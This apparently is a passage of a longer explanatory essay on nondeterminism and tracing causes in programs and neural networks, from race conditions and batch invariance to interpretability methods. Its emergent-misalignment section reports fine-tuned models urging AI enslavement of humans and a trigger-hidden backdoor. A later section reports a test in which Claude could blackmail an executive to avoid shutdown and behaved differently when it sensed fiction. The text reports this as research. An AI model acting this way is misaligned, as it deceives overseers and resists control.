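Nobody has proved how most systems will behave, so people find out by running them. The two simplest experiments are to run the system again unchanged, and to change one small thing and see what else changes. Both give surprising results, some of them from ordinary programs.

### Two threads and one counter

Suppose a shop's website counts its visitors with the instruction count ← count + 1. The processor carries this out in three steps. It reads the count from memory, adds 1, and writes the result back. If two visitors arrive together, two threads may do this at the same time:

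| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Count in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 7 | | 7 |
| 2 | | reads 7 | 7 |
| 3 | adds 1, gets 8 | | 7 |
| 4 | | adds 1, gets 8 | 7 |
| 5 | writes 8 | | 8 |
| 6 | | writes 8 | 8 |

Two people visited, but the count went up by only one. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the threads access memory. The threads' six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the total is right only in the two where one thread finishes before the other begins. Threads seldom overlap when traffic is light, so the program can pass a thousand tests and then undercount visitors during the Christmas rush.

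The error can be much larger. If two threads each add 1 a thousand times to a count of zero, the total can be anything from 2 to 2,000. To get 2, thread A reads the 0 and stalls while thread B completes 999 additions. A then writes 1, overwriting B's result. B reads that 1 for its last addition and stalls while A completes its other 999 additions. B then writes 2.

A programmer can prevent lost additions with a lock, which makes one thread wait until the other has finished. The threads in the first section that always got the same total from a column of whole numbers need a lock or something similar. A lock slows the program, because a waiting thread does no work. Even with a lock, the total can depend on the order of the additions when the numbers have fractions, because the computer rounds them.

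### A thousand identical requests

Even at temperature zero, a language model can answer the same request in different ways. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's large language model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

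Most neural networks run on graphics processors, which have many cores working at once. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order in which the cores finish can't be the main cause of different results from repeated runs, as many engineers had assumed it was. The lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. A typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

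The cause has three steps, starting with rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with each further 4, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch because this makes much better use of the processor. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores, where each request needs a sum of four numbers. With one request, the software splits the sum between the cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both cores have enough to do without splitting a sum, so each takes whole requests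 and adds a, b, c and d in sequence.

Finally, the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would always produce the same set of answers. But other people's requests are an input that no single user can see or hold fixed.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

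### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding errors occur throughout every forward pass, but they change the model's choice of token only where two tokens are nearly tied, which is why all 1,000 answers about Feynman agreed for the first 102 tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same request, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, so the model chose "have".

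Small errors in the scores change the probabilities most when two tokens are nearly tied. If there are only two candidate tokens and the first scores g higher than the second, the first has probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(-g)). A small error e in g changes p by about p(1 - p)e. An error of 0.02 therefore moves a probability of 50 per cent by half a percentage point, but a probability of 99 per cent by only a fiftieth of a point.

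In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test 50 times with different requests sharing the batch, using four models and four types of processor. The raw scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 10 and 90 per cent. About nine in ten of the recorded probabilities barely changed, but this understates the effect, because most of those belonged to tokens that had almost no chance of appearing. The variation was about the same size for all the models, including versions of one model with 270 million and 12 billion weights.

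Once the outputs of two runs differ by one token, they seldom match again for long. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs matched for almost no further stretch after it.

Changing the hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. One was a small "reasoning" model, which writes out long chains of steps before answering. On a test of 30 competition mathematics problems, its score had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the settings, and the standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000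 tokens. With so few problems, though, each answer was worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's score was fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, although the text of more than 90 per cent of its answers differed somewhere between settings.

Those results used a number format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant decimal digits. In a format with about seven digits, only 2.2 per cent of the answers differed, but that format needs roughly twice the memory and twice the time.

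Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more in large ones. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things. Yuan's group changed the number of processors at each batch size, whereas Fu's group used a single processor and changed the other requests. Neither finding gives a general rule about which batch size is safest.

### What repeatability costs

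Fixing the order of addition prevents the software from choosing the fastest order. With Thinking Machines Lab's first version, a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for a repeatable answer can slow down all the others in its batch, because the whole batch then has to use the slower operations. Eleven requests together produced 931 tokens a second in the normal mode, but 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

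Engineers have been finding ways to make output repeatable with less overhead. The system that Gond and colleagues built generates text quickly in the ordinary way, then recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size. If the two versions disagree, it goes back to the last matching token. More than half the requests needed no such correction, and the system can skip the check for requests that don't need repeatability.

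Zhao and colleagues instead used the fact that most operations give the same result for a request when the batch size is fixed, whatever else is in the batch. Their system processes each new prompt separately, then generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with their method. The method is inefficient when few people are using the service, because nearly all the computation then goes to dummy requests.

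They also prove that other users' requests can't affect an answer if the model, hardware and software stay the same. If two runs of a request are in the same state before a token, they compute the same probabilities, choose the same token and end in the same state. Their experiment tested this on only 32 requests per model, with at most eight tokens of output for each.

Getting identical results on different hardware is harder, but Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) have done it for the multiplications that make up most of a forward pass. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, they fixed the order of addition and used only operations whose results an international standard specifies to the last digit. Three generations of processor then gave identical results in all seven tests.

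They also came across a much simpler hidden input, the current date, which Llama 3.2, one of their models, receives with every request. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the change of date caused apparent differences between processors in up to 37.6 per cent of the requests.

### Whether one fixed answer hides the others

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against forcing a language model to give the same answer every time. A model computes probabilities for many possible answers, they say, and fixing one conceals how it might otherwise behave. They claim that tests with one fixed answer per question make models look more reliable than they are, hide abilities that show up only in some attempts, weaken methods that compare several lines of reasoning, and miss rare but dangerous replies.

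If a model with random sampling gives a dangerous reply to a question about once in 100 attempts, a test at temperature zero will probably never produce that reply, no matter how many times it is repeated. With random sampling, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once, and 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance.

Repeatability doesn't require temperature zero. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the program picks the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. The same probabilities and seed give the same token. LMSYS therefore lets users attach a seed to each request, which makes the answer repeatable at any temperature. Someone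 who runs a question with seeds 1 to 1,000 can see how the model's answers vary, and can later reproduce all 1,000 answers exactly.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from a stable distribution of outputs and from stable meaning, and they want engineers to prioritise the last two. Seeds make output identical without giving up a stable distribution, and they make the spread of outputs easier to interpret. In the Feynman test, "Queens, New York" appeared 992 times and "New York City" 8 times, yet rounding errors could only have changed the choice if the two were almost equally probable. Proper sampling would probably have produced them about equally often. The 80 different answers therefore reflected changes in server load and were a poor guide to the model's probabilities.

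The objection has some merit on cost. If repeatable runs take twice as long, the same budget buys half as many, and a tester looking for rare failures may prefer more runs, even if nobody can repeat them exactly.

### Six layers of variation in an agent

Seeds and batch invariance apply only to the model, and an agent also depends on its tools and surroundings. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, divide the variation in agents into six layers. Here they are for an agent that handles the shop's refund disputes:

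| Layer | How two runs might differ | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | The sampling program draws a different token | The same seed |
| Computing the probabilities | A busier server rounds differently | Fixed order of addition, same hardware and software |
| Assembling the model's input | A search returns a newer refund policy | A saved copy of the input |
| Interpreting the output | A slow reply triggers a second attempt | The same rules and timing |
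| Tools and surroundings | The order database has changed | Recorded replies from the tools |
| Business result | One customer gets a refund and another doesn't | Nothing directly, since it follows from the other five |

In an invented example, Hydari and Iqbal give the agent a 64 per cent chance of looking up the order first, 20 per cent of passing the case to a person, 14 per cent of asking a question and 2 per cent of refusing. These options may differ by only a few tokens in the model's output, but each sends the rest of the conversation in a different direction. In a chatbot, the same small difference might only change the wording.

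Their list shows why fixing the seed is not enough to repeat a run. If someone changes the order database between two runs, an agent that reads it ought to behave differently, as an ordinary program would. The list doesn't measure how much each layer contributes, which surely varies from one agent to another.

### Repeating the training

Engineers can also make model training repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what they have to hold fixed, including the code, data, settings, software, hardware and the random numbers that the training actually uses. It cites a group that exactly reproduced the training of six open-source models and one commercial one. LMSYS reports that two independent training runs of a model with 8 billion weights produced identical curves. For the largest models, the cost of a second training run is a bigger obstacle than rounding errors.

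Exact repeats let researchers check someone's results and also isolate the effect of a change. If two runs are identical when nothing changes, they can change one thing, run the training again, and know that every difference comes from that change.

### Small changes to a program

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that programs responded to small changes differently from any earlier machine. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he wrote that changing a single bit in a program can have "the most drastic consequences". A slightly worn gear usually makes a clock slightly wrong, but there is no such rule for software.

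The refund program's 30-day limit shows what he meant. The computer might store the number 30 as 32 bits, and flipping any one of them is an equally small change. Flipping the lowest bit turns 30 into 31, which affects only purchases that are exactly 30 days old. Flipping a bit near the middle can turn it into 1,048,606 days, or nearly 2,900 years, which effectively removes the time limit. Flipping the highest bit makes the number negative, and the program then refuses every customer.

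Many changes to a program do no visible harm. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2013), Eric Schulte and colleagues randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, 14 of them in real use. More than 30 per cent of the altered programs still passed all their tests. The result held for several programming languages and depended only weakly on how good the tests were.

The whole experiment can be done by hand on the refund program. All three ways to delete a line change what the program does. One of the three ways to swap two lines is harmless, because the program can check the age and the price in either order. Ten of the twelve ways to copy a line to another place are harmless, because checking the same condition twice gives the same answer. In total, 11 of the 18 edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

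A program can pass its tests and still have a fault. The three purchases from the first section all cost less than £100, so a program without line 2 would pass a test that used only those three, but it would pay out on a £5,000 watch. Some of the programs that survived in Schulte's experiments may have had similar faults, although his group concluded that survivors often still do their original job.

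Dijkstra wrote about what a small change can do, and Schulte measured what random changes usually do, so their claims are compatible. Neither the size of a change nor an average over many changes is enough to predict what a particular edit will do. For the refund program, reading three lines is enough. Prediction is harder for a large program, and by Rice's theorem no method can decide for every program whether an edit changes its behaviour. But programmers can limit what an edit can affect. If the part of the program that prints receipts has no access to the refund limit, a mistake in the receipts can't change who gets a refund.

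### Small changes to a training run

A change to a learned model's training has no such boundaries. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues copied a network during training, altered one copy very slightly, and trained the copies further under identical conditions. Near the start of training, even extremely small alterations reliably sent the copies towards different sets of weights. This effect weakened rapidly as they made the alteration later in training.

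A network with a single weight can behave in the same way. Suppose that it multiplies its input by w², and that the right output is the input itself. The error is then (w² - 1)², and both 1 and -1 are perfect values for w. A standard training rule with a small step size gives

w ← w + 0.4w(1 - w²)

If the weight starts at 0.001, it grows by about 40 per cent a step at first and gets close to 1 after about 25 steps. If it starts at -0.001, it ends up near -1, so a difference of 0.002 grows to about 2. But the weight goes to 1 from both 0.5 and 0.502, so that difference disappears.

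The two finished networks have opposite weights and identical behaviour, so a large distance between weights doesn't by itself show that two models will act differently. For this reason, Altıntaş and colleagues also compared what happened inside the networks, and tested how well a network worked with weights between those of the two copies. In the small example, the weight halfway between 1 and -1 is 0, and a network with that weight outputs zero for everything. When error rises between the two copies in this way, it means that training has led to two separate solutions.

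Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing one bit of one starting weight was enough to make two training runs diverge. The resulting models varied about as much as models did when the researchers changed a deliberate source of randomness, such as the order of the training examples. Networks that differ in this way tend to have similar overall scores but give different answers on individual cases, so a developer can often predict how accurate the next model will be without knowing which cases it will get wrong.

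### Emergent misalignment

These experiments altered training at random. Developers more often alter a model on purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They usually want to change one kind of behaviour and leave the rest unchanged.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It did so in about 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions that the group had selected, and the original model never did. On a larger set of questions that the group had chosen in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. Other researchers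 whom they asked beforehand had not expected the result.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user's request said it was for a computer security class. The insecure code therefore wasn't enough by itself to cause the effect, which depended on whether the reply deceived the user. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only if a certain marker appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have found nothing wrong.

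The same effect appears with training data other than code, and in smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

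Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Before fine-tuning, a model has learned from its training text to imitate many sorts of people, including malicious ones. One way to make it write insecure code is to make it more like a malicious character in general, which may be easier than teaching it to be malicious only about code. The researchers also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse most of the damage.

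Similarly, on a smaller scale, the change that got the coat refunded also made the refund network approve a refund for a mug that was too old. Both corrections were aimed at a few examples but acted through something that many other cases share. In the refund network, anyone can see which quantity that is and work out which purchases it affects. The explanation for language models is plausible and has experimental support, but it came after the discovery, and developers can't yet use it to list everything that fine-tuning on a new set of examples will change.

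### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model's errors may also differ from one attempt to the next. Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which takes its name from the idea that very intelligent agents may fail through incoherence more than through pursuing the wrong goal. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's answers are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they scatter around their own average. Suppose the shop owes a customer £40. A model that always outputs £44 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that outputs £36 half the time and £44 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its mean squared error is also 16. Averaging many answers corrects only the second model.

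For multiple-choice questions, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40 per cent of the time. When wrong, the first always picks the same option, while the second picks each of the three wrong options equally often. If each option is scored 1 when the model picks it and 0 when it doesn't, the squared errors add up to 1.2 on average for both models. Variance accounts for 40 per cent of this total for the first model and 60 per cent for the second. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total the model's error-incoherence.

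They found that the longer models spent reasoning and taking actions, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, but the result held after they accounted for difficulty. Model size had a less clear effect, with larger models more incoherent in some tests and less so in others.

This measure is a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.03 to 0.02, the share due to variance rises from 25 to 67 per cent, although the total error falls by three quarters. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a model is erratic in absolute terms. Random failures can also be harmful, for example when an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 50.

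Making the output repeatable does not remove this kind of error. If the second refund model must give the same answer every time, it will always return £44 or always return £36, so its scatter becomes a consistent error. Similarly, repeating Betley's fine-tuning on carefully controlled hardware could produce the same misaligned model each time, with identical weights. Engineers can now get this repeatability by using extra computing time, but no amount of computing time would have let them predict, before the first run, that fine-tuning on insecure code would change the model's answers about enslaving humans.

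## Tracing causes inside programs and inside networks

When a program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can pause it after each line and look at the values in memory. Suppose the shop's refund program has grown. It now prints loyalty points, and it lowers its price limit in months when the shop has already paid out a lot:

```
1  days = today - sold_on
2  points = price / 10
3  limit = 100
4  if month_total > 5000: limit = 80
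5  print(points)
6  ok = (days < 30) and (price < limit)
```

A customer returns the £90 coat after 27 days, in a month when refunds have reached £6,200, and the program refuses the refund. Stepping through the run, the programmer sees `days` become 27, `points` become 9 and `limit` become 100. The new rule in line 4 causes the refusal by lowering `limit` to 80, which makes line 6 set `ok` to false.

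This run has six steps, but a real one may have billions, so programmers rarely read a trace from the beginning. They usually start from the wrong value and work backwards.

### Slicing

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) showed how to automate the backward search. The user picks a statement and the variables to examine there. A slice is a version of the program with other statements deleted, in which those variables still take the same values at that statement whenever the original program finishes.

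Slicing the refund program on ok at line 6 starts with the variables that line 6 uses, which are days, price and limit. Line 1 sets days, and lines 3 and 4 set limit. None of these lines uses points, so whoever is investigating the refusal can skip lines 2 and 5 and read only the other four.

Weiser had found in an earlier study that experienced programmers do this in their heads. To see what slices of larger programs look like, he sliced 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 statements each. The slices kept runs of about 12 consecutive statements on average, so pieces of the original were still recognisable. Each compiler also had about nine statements that were in no slice, many of which computed statistics that the program never printed.

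No algorithm can always find the smallest slice. Weiser proved this using a program that performs a long calculation and then sets x to 1. The last instruction affects x only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect slicer would solve the halting problem. Practical slicers keep every line that might matter, so their slices can be too long but don't leave out a cause.

In *Dynamic Program Slicing*, Korel and Laski (1988) proposed slicing a single run instead. In the coat's run, line 4 overwrote the limit that line 3 had set, so the slice can leave out line 3 too. This slice is shorter, but it doesn't cover months with fewer refunds.

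A slicer also works correctly on the six lines of the refund network, but it is no use there because it can't remove any lines. The value of y depends on h1 and h2, which both depend on d and p. Slicing helps with ordinary programs because programmers keep the code for loyalty points separate from the code for refund limits, but nothing in training encourages that kind of separation.

### Delta debugging

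Slicing looks for the cause of a failure in the program's text, while delta debugging looks for it in the input. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes the delta debugging algorithm, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing input and checks whether the program still fails.

Suppose the shop's program crashes when it loads a file of eight orders. Orders 3 and 8 have the same reference number, which the program can't handle, but nobody knows this yet. The algorithm first tries each half of the file, then smaller pieces, then the file with one piece left out:

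| Test | Orders loaded | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 2 3 4, then 5 6 7 8 | no crash | try smaller pieces |
| 3–6 | each pair by itself | no crash | leave out one pair at a time |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | crash | drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | crash | drop 5 and 6 |
| 9–12 | 3, 4, 7 and 8 singly | no crash | leave out one order at a time |
| 13 | 4 7 8 | no crash | keep 3 |
| 14 | 3 7 8 | crash | drop 4 |
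| 15 | 3 8 | crash | drop 7 |

Neither order 3 nor order 8 caused a crash by itself in tests 9 and 12, so the search ends. A programmer who sees only these two orders will probably notice their matching reference numbers.

The algorithm guarantees that removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible input, because removing two parts at once might still leave a failure, and checking every combination would take far too long. It needs at most n² + 3n tests for an input of n parts, and often far fewer. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a web page of 896 lines that crashed the Mozilla browser when someone printed it. The algorithm reduced the page to one line in 57 tests, and then to the single tag `<SELECT>`. It also reduced the 95 mouse and keyboard actions in the bug report to three.

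The search can find the cause of the wrong failure. Zeller fed random characters to NROFF, a program that formats text, until it crashed. When he accepted any crash as a match, the input shrank to two or three characters, but these caused a different crash from the original. When he required the program to crash at the same point in its code, more than 50 characters remained.

Delta debugging only needs to observe whether a program fails, so it works without readable code. Researchers have long used the same idea on networks, though less systematically. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes a network that Dean Pomerleau trained in 1991 to steer a military vehicle. One day the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. He found the cause only after testing the network on many images. It had been following the grass at the side of the road, and the bridge had none.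 He learned what the network responded to, but not which weights caused the response.

### Why the network refused the coat

We can look inside the refund network. Setting h1 to zero raises the coat's y from about -0.15 to 0.21, and setting h2 to zero raises it to 0.14, as the first section showed. Either change alone is enough for a refund.

The refusal needed both h1 and h2, so their shares of the last sum are not a useful measure of how responsible each was. In that sum, h1 subtracts 0.36 and h2 subtracts 0.29, so h1 contributes 56 per cent of the total.

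Going back another step makes it harder to single out a cause. The sum inside h1 is 1.17 from the coat's age plus 0.36 from its price, minus 1.2. Removing either contribution would make the sum negative. The backward search in the six-line program led from ok to line 4, but in the network it leads from one pair of joint causes to another.

For a £150 television returned after 45 days, the network gives a y of about -2.2. Setting h1 to zero gives -0.76 and setting h2 to zero gives -0.99, so the result is still a refusal in both cases. Someone who tested one quantity at a time would conclude that neither matters.

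The original three-line program has the same redundancy. If we delete line 1, the program still refuses the television at line 2. Linear causality is useful in practice because the trace shows which line caused the refusal. The program stopped at line 1 and never reached line 2. The network, however, always computes both quantities and adds them, so there is no fact about which one caused the refusal.

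Large models have this kind of redundancy too. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled single layers of a language model and found that later layers often partly compensated.

### Activation patching and causal abstraction

Setting a quantity to zero is a crude intervention, because the rest of the network may never normally receive that value. Activation patching instead uses a value from another run. The researcher runs the network on one input and records its activations, the values it computes along the way. She then runs it on a second input, replaces one activation with the recorded value, and checks whether the output changes.

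The 15-day-old kettle has an h1 of zero, so copying that value into the coat's run gives the same 0.21 as before. Copying in the 45-day-old kettle's h1 of 0.91 instead lowers y to about -0.79. Patching therefore finds what matters for the difference between two particular inputs. One version of delta debugging does the same for programs by narrowing down the difference between an input that works and one that fails.

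In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where a language model looks up facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Their results pointed to the middle layers, at the last token of the landmark's name. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that such results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact.

Patching can also test a claim about what a network computes. Causal abstraction makes such claims exact. Suppose P translates the network's internal values into the variables of some simpler algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention on the translated parts,

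P(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

This resembles the condition that Israeli and Goldenfeld used for cellular automata, but adds interventions. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2021) turned it into a practical test that copies a value from one run into another and checks whether the network's and the algorithm's outputs still match.

For example, someone might claim that h1 represents "too old", that h2 represents "too expensive", and that the network refuses if either is true. Here is the test on two purchases that the network handles correctly:

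| Run | h1 | h2 | y | Network | Claimed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, 29 days, £65 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.15 | refund | refund |
| Chair, 10 days, £95 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.30 | refund | refund |
| Chair with the lamp's h1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | -0.05 | refuse | refund |

The lamp is not too old, so giving the chair the lamp's "too old" value should change nothing. But the network's output changes to a refusal, so the claim is false. Watching the network handle the lamp and the chair would not have revealed this. The hand-chosen weights from the first section pass the same test, except for purchases right at the limits.

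### Attribution graphs

A unit in a large language model usually has several unrelated functions, so a list of which units matter would explain little. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore built a replacement for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that is easier to interpret. They trained 30 million "features" to reproduce the computations of the model's units, with only a few features active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

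For a given prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence each other and the output. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes a stand-in for the network, they then check it by suppressing or adding features in the network itself.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". But the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

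In another case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers also inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan or the method missed the planning.

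Like Korel and Laski's slice, an attribution graph covers one run and may not apply to the next. But a slice contains every line that affected the result, whereas the graph leaves out weak connections and whatever the features fail to capture. The graph also takes as given the model's attention pattern, which determines what information moves from one word to another.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even those cases reveal only a small part of the mechanism. They write that searching a model for dangerous reasoning and finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. The Dallas and rabbit cases are good evidence that a model can contain steps a person can follow, but they are not a fair sample of what models do.

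### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tracing easier by changing how a small language model was trained. They forced nearly all of its weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model not needed for a given task, leaving what is called a circuit.

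One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later step copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text. A programmer would probably solve the problem in much the same way.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. As in program slicing, most of the network can therefore be left out when tracing a behaviour. But the researchers estimate that models with these smaller circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, and they had trouble keeping larger models readable. The experiment shows that ordinary networks are tangled partly because nothing in their training discourages it, but it doesn't yet offer a way to build a readable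 model that could compete with the leading ones.

### Swapping an unspoken step

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied ordinary models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They looked for the internal patterns that a model could put into words, even if it never does.

Their method measures how small changes inside the model affect what it writes. In the refund network, raising h1 by 0.01 always lowers y by 0.011 if nothing else changes. In a language model, the effect depends on the text, so Gurnee's group averaged it over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each. For each word in the vocabulary, this gives a pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

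In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken middle step for another of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new step in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked best at an earlier stage in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the middle step to find the answer, and that the swap doesn't work just because the "ant" pattern contains some of the pattern for "6".

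These patterns affect the model's answers far more than their size suggests. In a related experiment on 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the middle step into the part made up of such word patterns and the rest. The word patterns typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping them alone changed the answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when the researchers held the word patterns fixed.

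Another experiment shows the risk of inferring causes from a model's internal patterns without intervening on them. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" was present in every case, but only some tasks depended on it.

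The method can also show why a model passes a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model never did, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared while it was reading the emails, and when the researchers switched these off, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, though this doesn't prove that the model would misbehave in a real office, because switching off the patterns may have had other effects too.

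In an ordinary program, if someone changes a variable just before a line reads it, the line always uses the new value. In the best of Anthropic's models, the equivalent change failed in 30 per cent of trials. Some of these failures may be due to the lens, which in its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. In others, the model may have reached its answer by another route, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

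### More than one explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues raised the more basic problem that a successful explanation may not be the only one. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits in one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that different algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction on the same network.

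For example, a circuit with only h1 refuses a refund for the television, and so does a circuit with only h2. Testing other purchases helps tell them apart, because the circuit with only h2 would wrongly predict a refund for the 45-day-old kettle. But Méloux's networks had so few possible inputs that the group could check them all, and many explanations still remained.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation P can be. They also demonstrated this on the task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". Their translation reached a perfect score on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task.

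A translation can give the right answers by doing the computation itself. For example, someone could claim that a plain list of purchases follows the shop's refund rule, and offer as proof a translation that reads each purchase and applies the rule. The translation gives the right answer every time, but only because it contains the rule.

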